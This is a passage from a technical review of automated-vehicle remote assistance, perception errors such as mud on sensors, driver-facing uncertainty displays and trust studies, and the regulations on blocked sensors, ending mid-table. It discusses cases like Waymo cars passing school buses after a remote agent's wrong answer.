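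Waymo's two official descriptions of its system differ on how much its cars rely on human agents. In January, it told the state commission that cars unsure about a dark signal wait until an agent answers. Eighteen days later, it told Markey that cars usually resolve their questions without an agent. Both can be true of different kinds of request, but the general statement to Markey does not mention that for some questions the cars had to wait for a human answer.

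Waymo has since added an alarm for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and it can mark a region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. These changes should help in another power cut, but a single event can still make hundreds of cars uncertain at once. A dust storm that coats lenses across a city could also do this. On 4 July 2026, crowds and traffic around San Francisco's fireworks immobilised dozens of Waymo cars. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026) reports that the mayor then asked California for standards covering extraordinary conditions.

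### The school buses in Austin

In San Francisco the answers came late. In Austin, Texas, an agent gave a prompt answer that was wrong.

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had illegally passed such buses in Austin at least 19 times since the start of the school year. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025, and on 10 December Waymo notified the agency that it was recalling 3,067 cars to update their software.

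A month later, on the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car approached a bus that was picking up children from the other side of East Oltorf Street. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The weather was clear, the road was dry and it was daylight. The National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed what followed from video in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), which is still a preliminary account:

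1. The Waymo car stopped, the first vehicle to do so.
2. Three other vehicles drove past the bus.
3. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. A fourth vehicle drove past.
5. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo car drove on past the extended stop arms, and another vehicle followed it.

Nobody was hurt. The software had taken the right action, but the agent, who was meant to make it safer, reversed it. The agent was in the United States, so the distance to the Philippines, which worried lawmakers, wasn't a factor. The NTSB hasn't said what the agent saw or why the answer was wrong. Other vehicles driving past may have made the bus look inactive. Waymo measures its agents by handling time as well as correctness, which could encourage them to look only briefly.

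All the companies told Senator Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but his office concluded that the Austin case casts doubt on this claim. The software can refuse a path with a cyclist in it because it detects the cyclist. In Austin the lane was empty, and the danger was that a child might step into it. Once the software accepted the agent's mistaken report that the signals were off, it had no physical obstacle to stop for.

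The software could have weighed the answer against its own evidence instead. If agents get this question wrong with probability *e*, whichever way the true answer lies, a "No" changes the odds that the signals are on as follows:

$$\text{odds after}=\text{odds before}\times\frac{e}{1-e}$$

If agents are wrong 2% of the time, a "No" should lower the software's estimate that the signals were on from 99% to 67%, and the car should stay where it is. An estimate of 90% should fall to about 16%, which is still far too high for driving past children. Asking a second agent would take a few more seconds, and a second independent "No" would reduce the 16% to 0.4%.

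In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, the safety engineer Koopman disputes the idea that remote agents only advise. He argues that a person can count as a driver without having a steering wheel or pedals, and that a Waymo car could be said to drop to level 2 for some tens of seconds whenever it asks for help. That stretches the usual meaning of level 2, since the agent doesn't supervise the car's motion. But in Austin, the agent's answer determined whether the car moved, and that decision broke the law, even though the software controlled how the car moved.

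The NTSB is also looking at an incident from 14 January, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports one more from 25 March. In 2025 the testing firm TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance and confirmed that it follows the industry's guidelines. The audit covered training and working practices. Waymo's summary of it gives no error rate, and the company has not published one, though it must know roughly how often its agents are wrong because it scores them on correctness.

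## A remote operator who marks a false obstacle as clear road

A Waymo agent can suggest a path, but the car's software checks it against its own perception and may reject a path that runs through a phantom obstacle. In *The Perception Modification Concept to Free the Path of An Automated Vehicle* (2021), Feiler and Diermeyer of the Technical University of Munich proposed letting the remote operator correct the perception instead. They argue that a planner normally searches all the free space for a path, so if a person can see a drivable path that the planner has not found, the fault probably lies in the perception.

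Perception modification is a method for a vehicle that has stopped because of a false detection or one it can safely ignore, such as twigs, packaging or steam from a gully cover. Its developers expect such stops to continue because reducing missed obstacles tends to increase false ones.

### From the stop to the release

Suppose that a driverless car stops in a city street for steam from a gully cover. Feiler (2022), in *Modifizierung der maschinellen Wahrnehmung mittels Teleassistenz*, his doctoral dissertation, describes working controls for this situation. With them, the stop would go like this:

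1. The car asks for help and an operator connects. The screen shows live video inside a 3D model of the surroundings. Over the video, the software draws boxes for detected objects, points for lidar echoes, the blocked cells of the occupancy grid and the planned path. The box around the steam is red.
2. The operator decides that the car can drive through the steam and clicks points on the road around the box to form a polygon. The box turns blue.
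3. The operator asks for a preview. The planner ignores the detections inside the polygon and shows its new path, but its commands do not yet reach the steering or brakes.
4. The operator releases the car, which drives at 4 kilometres an hour unless the operator sets another speed.
5. The operator watches the polygon while the car crosses it. One key withdraws the polygon and another triggers emergency braking.
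6. The approval ends when the car has driven over the spot.

The low speed gives the operator time to correct a mistake. If two seconds pass between a change in the street and the start of braking, a car at 4 kilometres an hour covers 2.2 metres and then stops within 10 centimetres. At 30 kilometres an hour, it would travel about 22 metres in total before stopping.

The operator is responsible only for the marked polygon. The car's software handles everything outside it and does all the steering and braking, so the operator has much less to watch than a remote driver. But the operator is also responsible for anything that enters the polygon after the release. If a child steps into it, the software ignores the child as it ignores the steam, and only the operator can stop the car. The polygon should therefore be no larger than necessary.

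### Why the operator marks an area

The planner receives the surroundings in two forms, a list of objects and an occupancy grid. If the operator deletes the steam from the list but the grid still has blocked cells there, the car stays where it is. It also stays if the operator corrects only the grid. The operator can correct both by drawing a polygon around the steam, because the software can ignore every listed object and every blocked cell inside it.

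Clicking on the false object would be quicker, but Feiler rejected this for two reasons. Tracking software sometimes loses an object and then reports it as a new one, which the operator would have to mark again. The grid also has no objects to click on, so the operator would have to select its cells one by one.

An added module applies the operator's correction by filtering the perception system's output before it reaches the planner. The perception system does not change and continues to detect the steam as an obstacle. This method requires software with a separate perception output. A single neural network that turns camera images directly into driving commands generally has no object list or grid to correct. Brecht, Gehrke and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements*, knew of no remote-operation method designed for such networks.

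### Five cases in a simulator

Feiler and Diermeyer tested the idea in a driving simulator with five cases:

- a false obstacle in the object list only;
- a false obstacle in the grid only;
- a false obstacle in both;
- a false obstacle in the grid, one metre in front of a real object;
- a real obstacle, correctly detected.

The operator could get the car moving again whenever the stop was unnecessary, and recognised the stops that were correct. The paper reports no number of operators or attempts, no times and no error rate, so it shows that the method can work but not how reliably people use it.

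The case with a real object one metre behind the false one is the most demanding, because the polygon has to end in the gap. The software treats every click as a point on the ground. If the operator clicks on something above the ground, the point lands further away, at

$$x=\frac{d\,H}{H-y}$$

where *H* is the height of the viewpoint, *d* the distance to the thing clicked on and *y* the height of the click above the road. From a viewpoint 2 metres up, a click half a metre above the road on a box 6 metres away lands 8 metres away. That is far enough to include the real object. The preview should reveal the mistake, since the planned path would then run through the real object. From 10 metres up, the same click lands only 6.3 metres away.

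The researchers created the false obstacles artificially, and the simulated car could only follow a straight path and brake. Its object list and grid both came from a single-layer lidar, while the operator watched camera video. The operator therefore relied on a different sensor from the software, which would not be true if a muddy camera had caused the stop.

The 2021 paper also assumed, without measuring it, that correcting perception is less tiring than driving remotely. Feiler later tested this on trained participants, using skin conductance, heartbeat and a questionnaire. Brecht and colleagues report that correcting perception involved a lower mental load than direct remote control. Feiler's explanation is that a remote driver has to judge the car's size, speed and distance from flat video, without feeling the car move. An operator who only classifies an obstacle doesn't need to do most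 of this.

### Expert ratings

Brecht and colleagues, also in Munich, compared perception modification with five other ways of helping a vehicle remotely. Eight experts from research and industry watched simulated videos of five situations. In one, bad weather produces a false obstacle that stops the car in a one-way street. For each situation, the experts rated every method from one to five on several criteria and then ranked the methods. The table gives the resulting ranks, where 1 is best. The last three columns are based on ratings averaged over all five situations.

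| Method | What the operator does | False obstacle in bad weather | Mental demand | Risk from operator's mistakes | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct control | Steers and brakes remotely | 4 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Shared control | Does the same, but software can override unsafe commands | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Trajectory guidance | Sets a path and speeds for the car to follow | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
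| Waypoint guidance | Sets points from which the car plans its own route | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Collaborative planning | Chooses between paths that the car suggests | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Perception modification | Corrects what the car has detected | 1 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

Shared control came last for the false obstacle, probably because software that prevents collisions would also stop the operator from driving through an obstacle that isn't there. It still came first in the overall vote because it suits the widest range of situations. Perception modification tied for second overall with collaborative planning, but it came last at an unmapped construction site and at a busy junction, where half the experts thought it could not help at all.

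The experts also ranked perception modification first for speed, but they assumed that the operator could disconnect immediately after sending the correction. Feiler's operator has to watch the polygon until the car has crossed it. The rank for controllability may be too low, because the experts thought that an operator who assists a car generally can't change a decision after sending it, whereas Feiler's operator can withdraw the polygon or stop the car. Nobody in the workshop used a working system, so the ranks partly reflect what each expert imagined.

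*Interaction Methods for Teleoperation*, by Nick, Käppler and Deml, reports a laboratory study at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in which 18 participants used the controls to help a car in six street scenes filmed on a rainy day. For perception modification, they labelled the obstacle "free", "static object" or "dynamic object" instead of drawing a polygon. This method's workload score was 5.0 on a scale from 1 to 21, compared with 6.9 for drawing a path and 6.2 for setting waypoints. It was also the fastest, averaging 28 seconds against 34 and 36, although these time differences could be due to chance. Pressing one of three buttons is naturally easier than drawing, and the study did not measure whether participants chose the right label.

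### A robot that overlooks a banana

In *Happily Error After* (2023), Wozniak, Stower and colleagues tested a different kind of correction in Stockholm. A robot arm stood at a table with a toy hammer, a screwdriver and a banana, and the researchers made its software miss one of the objects each time. The 56 participants compared the robot's virtual model of the table with live camera images, added the missing object to the model and told the robot to pick it up. Each participant did this four times in virtual reality and four times with a screen, mouse and keyboard.

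On the first attempt, people took 81 seconds to add the object in virtual reality and 35 seconds on the screen. They got faster with practice in virtual reality but not on the screen, and in later attempts the two took about equally long. Virtual reality was faster for the next step, placing the object, but no more accurate. Most participants preferred virtual reality, though some expected discomfort or headaches from longer use, which would matter for an operator working a full shift.

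The study shows that untrained people can correct a robot's perception when they have a clear picture to compare it with. It is weaker evidence about phantom obstacles, because every attempt contained an error and participants never had to decide whether the robot was right. Many participants also moved objects that the robot had detected correctly, because they could not tell what counted as an error. On a road, such unnecessary corrections could be dangerous, because a vehicle can drive into a real object that an operator has deleted by mistake, whereas an object added by mistake makes it avoid empty space.

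### From the simulator to the street

*Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (Majstorović, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) reports that the robotaxi company Zoox showed its own version of perception modification on the streets of San Francisco in a 2022 video. Such a demonstration shows what the controls look like but not how often an operator marks a real obstacle as clear road. *How to Assist the Perception of Automated Vehicles Remotely* (Kerbl and Diermeyer, 2026) presents an extended version with a proof of concept. There appears to be no published trial in which operators had to tell false obstacles from real ones on a real vehicle with a dirty camera.

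### When the operator looks through the same mud

An operator can often recognise mud in the video but can't see what is behind it. Drawing a polygon marks the area there as drivable for the car, but an operator who sees only an opaque patch has no evidence that the road is clear.

Bayes' rule shows how little such an approval is worth:

$$\text{odds of a real obstacle after approval}=\text{odds before}\times\frac{P(\text{approve}\mid\text{real})}{P(\text{approve}\mid\text{false})}$$

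If the operator can't see behind the mud, both probabilities are the same, and the approval leaves the odds unchanged. The table assumes 10,000 stops, of which 50 are for real obstacles, about the same share as in the earlier example of a muddy lens. An operator with a clear view approves 2% of the real obstacles and 98% of the false ones. An operator who sees only mud approves 90% of both, because it is nearly always just mud. (All these rates are invented.)

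| Operator's view | False obstacles cleared | Real obstacles cleared | Share of approvals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and independent | 9,751 | 1 | 0.01% |
| Same muddy camera | 8,955 | 45 | 0.5% |

The operator behind the muddy camera marks 45 real obstacles as clear road instead of one. Yet 99.5% of this operator's approvals are correct, so with experience the habit will seem safe. The same can happen to a mine controller who keeps clearing trucks to proceed after they have stopped for dust.

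Mud on the lens also causes a practical problem, because Feiler's polygon is fixed to the road while the phantom moves with the car. If the polygon extends 2 metres beyond the phantom, the phantom leaves it after the car has driven 2 metres, and the car stops again. The car can never drive over the detection, which is what should end the approval. A polygon that moved with the car would avoid the repeated stops, but it would make the software ignore everything at that distance while the car kept driving.

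The repeated stops at least give the operator a clue. The car could also test the obstacle by reversing half a metre, if the space behind it is clear. A real obstacle 5 metres away would then appear 5.5 metres away, while one caused by dirt would still appear at 5. This test can identify a false obstacle, but it can't rule out a real one hidden behind the same dirt.

The operator needs to see the unprocessed video beside the version with detection boxes, or be able to switch the boxes off, because a red box around a dark blot makes it look more like an object. Restored images would be more dangerous still, because software that fills in hidden areas with clear road would give the operator a reason to mark the road as clear. All 18 participants in the Karlsruhe study rated the front view 7 out of 7 for relevance, so an operator is likely to rely on that picture even when it is poor.

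When mud covers a camera, lidar can give the remote operator an independent view. Kuczma, Tadeja and Nowicki (2026), in *Revisiting Direct Control*, had 18 people remotely drive a real car-sized vehicle around a course of cones, using cameras, lidar or both. Participants rated their workload at 35 out of 100 with both, 43 with cameras alone and 48 with lidar alone. They completed the course in 144 seconds with both, 149 with cameras alone and 168 with lidar alone. People can manoeuvre with lidar alone, but they find it harder. However, the lenses were clean, the weather was good, and participants had to steer rather than judge whether an obstacle existed.

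The lidar display would need to change for an operator to make that judgement. Kuczma and colleagues filtered out points at ground level to keep the display simple. On such a display, clear road looks the same as a place from which the lidar received no echo. An operator checking a suspected phantom needs to see the ground points, because an echo from the road surface shows that the beam reached it without hitting anything on the way. Lidar may also detect an object on the road without showing whether it is a harmless empty bag or a rock.

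**Sensor-health labels.** A label such as "front camera 40% blocked" would warn the operator not to trust the picture, and shading would show which part was blocked. The Karlsruhe participants rated the relevance of sensor information at only 2.4 out of 7, but no sensor was faulty in any of their scenes, so they had no use for it. Bogg and Birrell (2026) found in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* that a visual alert reduced unnecessary human intervention in an automated vehicle, which suggests that a well-designed message can change what people decide. The software could also be set to release a polygon behind a blocked part of the camera image only if another sensor has measured clear road there. This rule would not depend on the operator noticing the label, but it would fail if the soiling detector missed the mud.

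Feiler requires the operator to recognise cases the method can't solve, including when something blocks the operator's view of the marked area. The Karlsruhe interface had no "cannot tell" button, so unsure participants still had to choose one of the three labels. In a related method from *Dynamic Collaborative Path Planning for Remote Assistance of Highly-Automated Vehicles* (Majstorović and Diermeyer, 2023), the car suggests up to three paths and the operator can reject them all. The car can also stop at any time and ask again.

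Refusing is only useful if the operator has a better option. Feiler suggests switching to another method, such as direct control, but a remote driver would be looking through the same muddy camera, without the software's obstacle detection as a safeguard. The car could instead clean the lens and ask again, or wait for someone to come and look at the road. Either takes longer than drawing a polygon, so a company that judges its operators mainly by speed would discourage them from refusing.

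## Displays that show drivers what the car perceives

A driver in the car has an advantage over a remote operator, because mud on a camera doesn't affect the view through the windscreen. A driver who knows what the software has detected can compare it with the road. Carmakers can display either the detected objects or the software's confidence, and researchers have tested both kinds of display in simulators and with videos. None of the experiments described here used a muddy lens, but several tested similar conditions.

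### Showing how sure the car is

*Presenting System Uncertainty in Automotive UIs for Supporting Trust Calibration in Autonomous Driving* (Helldin and colleagues, 2013) describes an early simulator experiment in which 59 Swedish drivers travelled through snow in a self-driving car. One group had seven bars in the instrument cluster that showed how well the car could cope, and the other group had no such display. Drivers with the bars took control faster when they needed to, although they spent more time looking away from the road. They also trusted the automation less.

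The extra time drivers spend looking away from the road is an advantage only if they are allowed to do something else. In a car with driver assistance, the driver must still supervise, and cannot do so while watching the bars instead of the road.

*Automation Transparency* (Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, 2019) tested a more detailed display in fog. The 34 participants spent 20 minutes in a simulator, searching for targets on a tablet while a level 3 car drove along a motorway at 70 miles an hour. Visibility varied in four steps between about 1,000 metres and 91 metres. One group saw an animated heart that beat 50 times a minute in clear air and 140 times in the thickest fog. The display flashed red whenever the rate rose.

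At the end, in the thickest fog, the car asked the driver to take control seven seconds before it would have hit a stopped vehicle.

| Measure | Without the heart | With the heart |
|---|---|---|
| Time to the driver's first steering or pedal input | 2.36 s | 2.09 s (not significant) |
| Smallest time to collision | 1.64 s | 2.77 s |
| Highest sideways acceleration | 2.45 m/s² | 1.64 m/s² |

Time to collision is how long the car would take to hit the obstacle if nobody changed speed or direction. Drivers with the heart kept a larger margin and swerved less sharply, although they did not react significantly faster. They were probably better prepared. At 70 miles an hour, a car travels about 219 metres in seven seconds. If the fog stayed as thick, the stopped vehicle came into view only about four seconds after the request, so drivers first had to respond without seeing it.

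The eye-tracking results support this explanation. When the fog set in, drivers with the heart shifted about 22 percentage points of their viewing time from the tablet to the road. Drivers without it did not significantly change where they looked, and their trust in the car stayed the same. They could see the fog whenever they looked up, but they did not treat it as a reason to doubt the automation. Drivers may therefore need a warning about the car's limits even in conditions they can see for themselves.

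However, the simulator set the heart rate directly from the true visibility, so the experiment shows how drivers respond to a perfect measure of the car's limits. A real car would have to estimate its limits, and the estimate can be wrong.

Studies disagree on whether such displays raise or lower trust. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) contrasts Helldin's bars, which lowered trust, with a simple human-like symbol that raised it in another 2013 experiment. For safety, whether trust rises or falls matters less than whether it follows the car's reliability, which researchers call calibrated trust. In the fog experiment, trust fell as visibility got worse, but only among drivers who had the display.

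### Showing what the car has detected

The other approach is to mark detected objects, so that drivers can judge the car's perception for themselves. Colley, Eder and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of Semantic Segmentation Visualization on Trust, Situation Awareness, and Cognitive Load*, coloured in the vehicles, people and signs that a car had recognised. In their first online study, 32 people watched simulated rides in which the colouring was perfect. They rated their situation awareness higher with the colours directly over the scene than without colours, and found this overlay less demanding than looking at a separate tablet.

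The second study was more realistic. It used a video of a drive through the German city of Ulm, coloured by a real neural network whose detections flickered. The 41 viewers again rated their awareness higher with the colours than without them (21.0 against 16.6), but their trust was almost the same (3.32 against 3.31). One viewer wrote that the display "made me realize, how bad the recognition still works".

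Most viewers seem to have concluded otherwise, since on average they rated the car's ability to recognise objects higher with the flickering colours than without them. A viewer notices each object that lights up and can easily overlook one that doesn't. Nobody in either study had to take over from the car, so the results reflect what people felt, not how well they supervised it.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, did test takeovers, and in the situation where drivers most need help. In a silent failure, the car doesn't recognise a hazard and gives no warning. The 48 participants rode in a simulated level 2 car and each met six such failures, including a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car. The researchers divided them into four groups:

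- One group had no added display.
- Another saw boxes around detected objects on the view ahead.
- A third saw a green line for the path that the car planned to take over the next three to five seconds.
- The last group saw both the boxes and the line.

When the car failed, the display showed the error: either the hazard had no box, or the green line ran straight through it. The table compares each display with having no display.

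| Display | Self-rated awareness | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 0.61 points higher | No significant difference |
| Planned path | No significant difference | 15.5 points higher |
| Both | No significant difference | 20.8 points higher |

The average trust score was 46, so increases of 15 to 21 points are large. They are also worrying, because drivers gave these ratings after the car had failed. A smooth green line makes a car seem to be driving well even when the line leads into a pedestrian. Drivers were also less aware with the line and boxes together than with the boxes alone, possibly because the view became cluttered.

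None of the displays directly increased successful takeovers. But drivers with higher awareness took over more often, and in a further analysis all three displays raised awareness, so Wang and colleagues conclude that the displays help indirectly. The evidence for this is weak because participants rated their awareness after each event, when they knew whether they had caught the failure, and catching it may have raised the rating.

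The measure of success was also generous. Any clear movement of the wheel or brake before the collision counted, and the simulation then skipped ahead as if the driver had avoided the hazard. On average, drivers acted 1.1 seconds before the collision, which at 50 kilometres an hour is barely enough time to stop even with immediate full braking. Lighting had a much larger effect than the displays, since the odds of a takeover were about 15 times lower at night.

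### Four messages about one muddy lens

Suppose a car with driver assistance is on a clear road in daylight when mud hits its front camera, and the software mistakes the dark patch for a stopped vehicle. The car could display any of four messages.

| Message | What the driver could infer | What the driver could do |
|---|---|---|
| "Camera blocked" | The car's picture of the road ahead is unreliable, whether or not it contains an obstacle | Drive without assistance, use the washer, or stop and wipe the lens |
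| "I am unsure" | Something has made the automation less reliable | Watch the road more closely and prepare to take over |
| "I see an obstacle here" | The road at that spot is empty, so the detection is false | Press the accelerator to override the braking |
| "Take over now" | The automation may stop working at any moment | Take control at once, then look for the reason |

"Camera blocked" is the most useful message because it gives both the cause and the remedy. A driver who reads it also knows not to rely on the car to brake for a real obstacle. But the car can display the message only if its software has detected that something, such as mud, is covering the camera.

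A display that signals only that the car is unsure worked well in the fog experiment, where drivers who looked up could see why the heart on the display was beating faster. If the cause is mud on the lens, a driver who looks up sees a clear road and has good reason to think the warning is wrong. Colley and colleagues point out that such abstract displays hide the source of the uncertainty. The source matters because waiting may solve a problem with fog but won't remove mud from the lens.

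A display of detected obstacles lets the driver check for false detections, even when the software has not recognised them as errors. Without such a display, a driver who feels the car brake on an empty road may wonder whether it has detected something the driver has missed. If the display shows a box around empty road, the driver can see that the detection is false. If the car is braking at 4 metres per second squared, a driver who overrides it half a second sooner loses about 7 kilometres an hour less speed, which also helps the driver behind. If the box stays the same distance ahead as the car moves, the driver may even guess that the camera is dirty.

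In a simulator study with 28 drivers, Woide, Colley and colleagues (2022) found that people who could verify the system's information trusted it more, felt less conflict with it and rejected fewer of its overtaking manoeuvres. On a clear day the driver can see that a phantom obstacle isn't there, but in fog or low sun the driver may not see well enough to tell, and would be guessing if they overrode the brakes.

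The message "Take over now" gets the fastest response but gives the driver the least explanation. It is appropriate when the car is about to stop steering. On a clear road, it could startle a driver into braking or swerving unnecessarily, and a driver who finds no danger may respond more slowly the next time.

A car could use more than one of these messages. Once its software detects the mud, it could display "camera blocked" and mark the hidden area on its picture of the road. It could keep "take over now" for when it can no longer drive safely. Before the software detects the mud, the driver can notice the problem on the display only from the detected objects it shows.

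### When the car is wrong and sure of itself

A confidence display is useless if the software makes a mistake without becoming less confident, and mud can easily have this effect. A typical neural network gives each possible answer a score and turns the scores into probabilities. With a score of *z_o* for "obstacle" and *z_c* for "clear road", the displayed confidence in an obstacle is

$$p=\frac{e^{z_o}}{e^{z_o}+e^{z_c}}$$

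*p* is 99.3% whether the scores are 6 and 1 or −10 and −15, because it depends only on the difference between them. An image of mud may look little like any obstacle or road in the training data, but if it looks slightly more like an obstacle, the network can still classify it as one with near certainty. Its confidence depends only on how the available options compare, and it has no option for a dirty lens.

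Engineers can adjust a network so that when it gives a confidence of 90%, it is right 90% of the time. But they have to do this with a set of test images, and if nearly all of those come from clean lenses, the adjustment doesn't hold for dirty ones.

An occupancy grid counts every reading of the same dirt on a sensor as new evidence of an obstacle. Within a fraction of a second, a display based on the grid would go from showing the obstacle as doubtful to showing it as nearly certain. To the driver, the car would seem to have confirmed that the obstacle was there.

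A display of the car's confidence can leave a driver worse off than no display. Suppose a driver has learned over months that the car is right whenever its confidence is high. Mud on a sensor then makes the car brake for an obstacle that isn't there, and the display shows high confidence. The driver can see that the road is empty and would probably trust that without the display, but may hesitate with it. If the mud instead hides a real obstacle, the display shows a clear road with high confidence, and the driver has less reason to look up.

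Of these studies, Wang's experiment comes closest to testing this situation. The green line was wrong and gave no indication of uncertainty, and drivers who saw it trusted the car more.

To avoid the problem, the displayed confidence has to depend on something other than the network that made the mistake. For example, it could drop when a separate soiling detector is triggered or when the radar and camera data conflict. Many displays also draw a normal-looking road in areas the camera can't see. They should shade those areas instead, so the driver knows where to look.

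### Trust after visible errors

Drivers who can see the car's mistakes may lose trust in it. *A Transparency Paradox?* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 39 people who rode as passengers in a virtual-reality car that announced what it detected and why it acted. The car obeyed the rules and avoided collisions in every ride, and its only mistakes were in the announcements, such as calling a pedestrian a cyclist. The last two columns give average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

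| Announcements | How many were wrong | Perceived safety | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague ("vehicle", "road user") | Any errors hidden | 4.89 | 2.81 |
| Specific | 1 of 22 | 4.93 | 2.79 |
| Specific | 12 of 24 | 3.86 | 3.93 |

One mistake in 22 made no measurable difference, but when half the announcements were wrong, passengers felt less safe and more anxious. Hiding the errors kept them as calm as near-perfect perception did. (The paper's abstract reports that vague announcements made people feel less safe, but its figures don't support this.)

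The added anxiety has little benefit for a passenger who can't intervene, but it may be a sensible response for a driver who is supposed to supervise. One passenger wanted to look at the buildings but kept checking the car's decisions, as the driver of a level 2 car must, because so many announcements were wrong.

Over a longer period, trust can rise despite visible errors. In *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction* (Jansen, Colley and colleagues, 2025), 50 people watched videos of city drives each morning and evening for three days. Real neural networks marked road users and predicted which pedestrians would cross, and the videos included the networks' mistakes. On a five-point scale, average trust rose from 3.43 on the first day to 3.92 on the third, and people also felt safer.

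Viewers' trust rose over the three days, even though the networks stayed the same and the car's abilities had not improved. Viewers saw dozens of small errors that had no consequences, because a person had driven the car in the videos, and they may have concluded that such errors don't matter. The study had no group without the display, so trust could also have risen because viewers grew used to the rides.

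Trust can return quickly after a more serious error too. Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz (2019), in *Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles*, studied pedestrians who relied on a display on the outside of a car to decide when to cross. Their trust fell sharply after the display gave wrong information, but it soon recovered. If drivers behave the same way, seeing a phantom obstacle on their display may have little effect on how closely they watch the road a few days later, even if the mud that caused the error is still on the lens.

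People also judge a car by the quality of its display. Colley, Rädler and colleagues (2022) found in *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations on Trust* that viewers who disliked a display also thought less of the car's abilities. A carmaker could therefore gain trust by smoothing away the flicker to make the display more pleasant, without improving the detector. This would remove one of the few signs that the software is performing poorly.

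### Distraction and ignored warnings

Every display takes some attention. In the fog experiment, drivers with the heart display spent about 12% of their viewing time looking at it before the takeover request. They reported more effort and completed fewer search tasks than drivers without it, even in clear air, and particularly disliked having to check the display for changes.

This drawback was acceptable in that experiment because most of the attention came from the tablet. For each additional second that drivers spent looking at the heart in thick fog, they spent about three more looking at the road. Drivers who already watch the road aren't looking at a tablet, so each glance at a display in the instrument cluster takes their eyes off traffic. The case for a confidence display is therefore weakest for the drivers who supervise the car best.

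Marking objects directly on the view ahead means drivers don't have to glance down, but the marks can cover what lies behind them or draw attention away from anything unmarked. Looking straight at something but failing to notice it because of attending to something else is called inattentional blindness. *Inattentional Blindness with Augmented Reality HUDS* (2025) studied this on real roads. Marking fewer things may help. *How different levels of semantic segmentation affect human perception of driving scenes* found that colouring only selected types of object usually let people perceive a scene as well as a realistic view did, and sometimes better.

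Drivers don't need to look for sounds and flashes, but they stop responding to warnings that are often false, which is known as alarm fatigue or the cry-wolf effect. In the earlier example with invented failsafe classifiers, the low cutoff caught 95 of 100 degraded minutes and 9% of its alerts were correct, while the high cutoff caught 60 and 55% of its alerts were correct. If drivers eventually heeded alerts about as often as the alerts were correct, they would respond in about 8 of the degraded minutes with the low cutoff and about 33 with the high one, so the more sensitive classifier would protect them less.

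A quieter alert, like Tesla's without the chime, is less annoying but easier to miss. In Holländer's study, malfunctions led pedestrians to ignore the display altogether. The researchers say this makes overtrust worse, because people who ignore a display also miss its correct warnings.

Stating the cause of an alert could slow the process by which drivers learn to ignore alerts. If a car displays "camera blocked" and the driver finds mud on the lens, the driver can see that the alert was correct, even if nothing dangerous happened. If the car displays "I am unsure" on a clear road, the driver has nothing to check, so correct and false alerts look the same and the driver may learn to ignore both. Carmakers could also match the signal to the urgency, with a lasting symbol on the display for a partly blocked camera and a sound only when the driver has to act. Apart from any sounds required by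 law, drivers would then have fewer to get used to.

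## What the law requires when sensors are blocked

Carmakers choose most of what appears on a driver's display, but the law requires some warnings. Rules on blocked sensors differ in whether the vehicle must detect the blockage, how soon it must do so, what it must do next, and whom it must notify.

The rules come from three legal systems. In countries that apply UN vehicle regulations, including EU members, an authority approves each type of vehicle before the maker can sell it. In the United States, makers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and NHTSA checks them afterwards. China writes its own mandatory standards, whose numbers begin with GB.

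| Rule | What it covers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | Automated lane keeping (level 3) | In force since January 2021; 01 series of amendments since January 2023 |
| UN Regulation 171 | Driver assistance (level 2) | In force since September 2024; 01 series since September 2025 |
| UN Regulation 185 | Automated driving systems | Draft; in force from late January 2027 at the earliest |
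| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Fully automated vehicles | In force since September 2022; amended in March 2026 |
| FMVSS 127 (US) | Automatic emergency braking | Compliance due by September 2029; challenged in court |
| GB 47955—2026 (China) | Driver assistance | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| China's level 3 and 4 standard | Automated driving systems | Takes effect on 1 July 2027 |
| GB 39901-2025 (China) | Automatic emergency braking | Takes effect on 1 January 2028 |

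### Automated lane keeping

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the forum for vehicle regulations, contains detailed rules on degraded sensing. The regulation covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 kilometres an hour, on roads with a physical barrier between the two directions and no pedestrians or cyclists. United Nations treaty records list 57 parties to it.

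The system must continuously check for failures and verify its detection range, the distance at which it can reliably recognise a target (paragraphs 2.10, 2.12 and 5.1.6). It must also detect and compensate for environmental conditions that shorten this range (7.1.5). One example of a self-check in the regulation is confirming that the system has detected at least one object at the maker's declared range since the car started. This could reveal a lens that was muddy at the start of a drive, but not mud that arrived an hour later, so the maker also needs another method.

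The system must immediately ask the driver to take over when it detects a failure that prevents it from meeting the regulation's requirements (5.4.2.3) or an unplanned event, such as bad weather, that requires a handover (5.4.2.2). But the regulation sets no time limit for detecting either one. A system that took a minute to recognise mud on a sensor and then warned the driver at once would comply with both paragraphs, although driving unsafely for that minute could breach the general duty to avoid unreasonable risk (5.1.1). NHTSA has asked Tesla how long detection takes in Full Self-Driving.

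If the driver doesn't respond, the car must stop by itself. The table shows the sequence for a car that travels at 108 kilometres an hour until it starts braking, then slows at 4 metres per second squared, the most the regulation normally allows for this kind of stop (5.5.2).

| Time after the request begins | What the system must do | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
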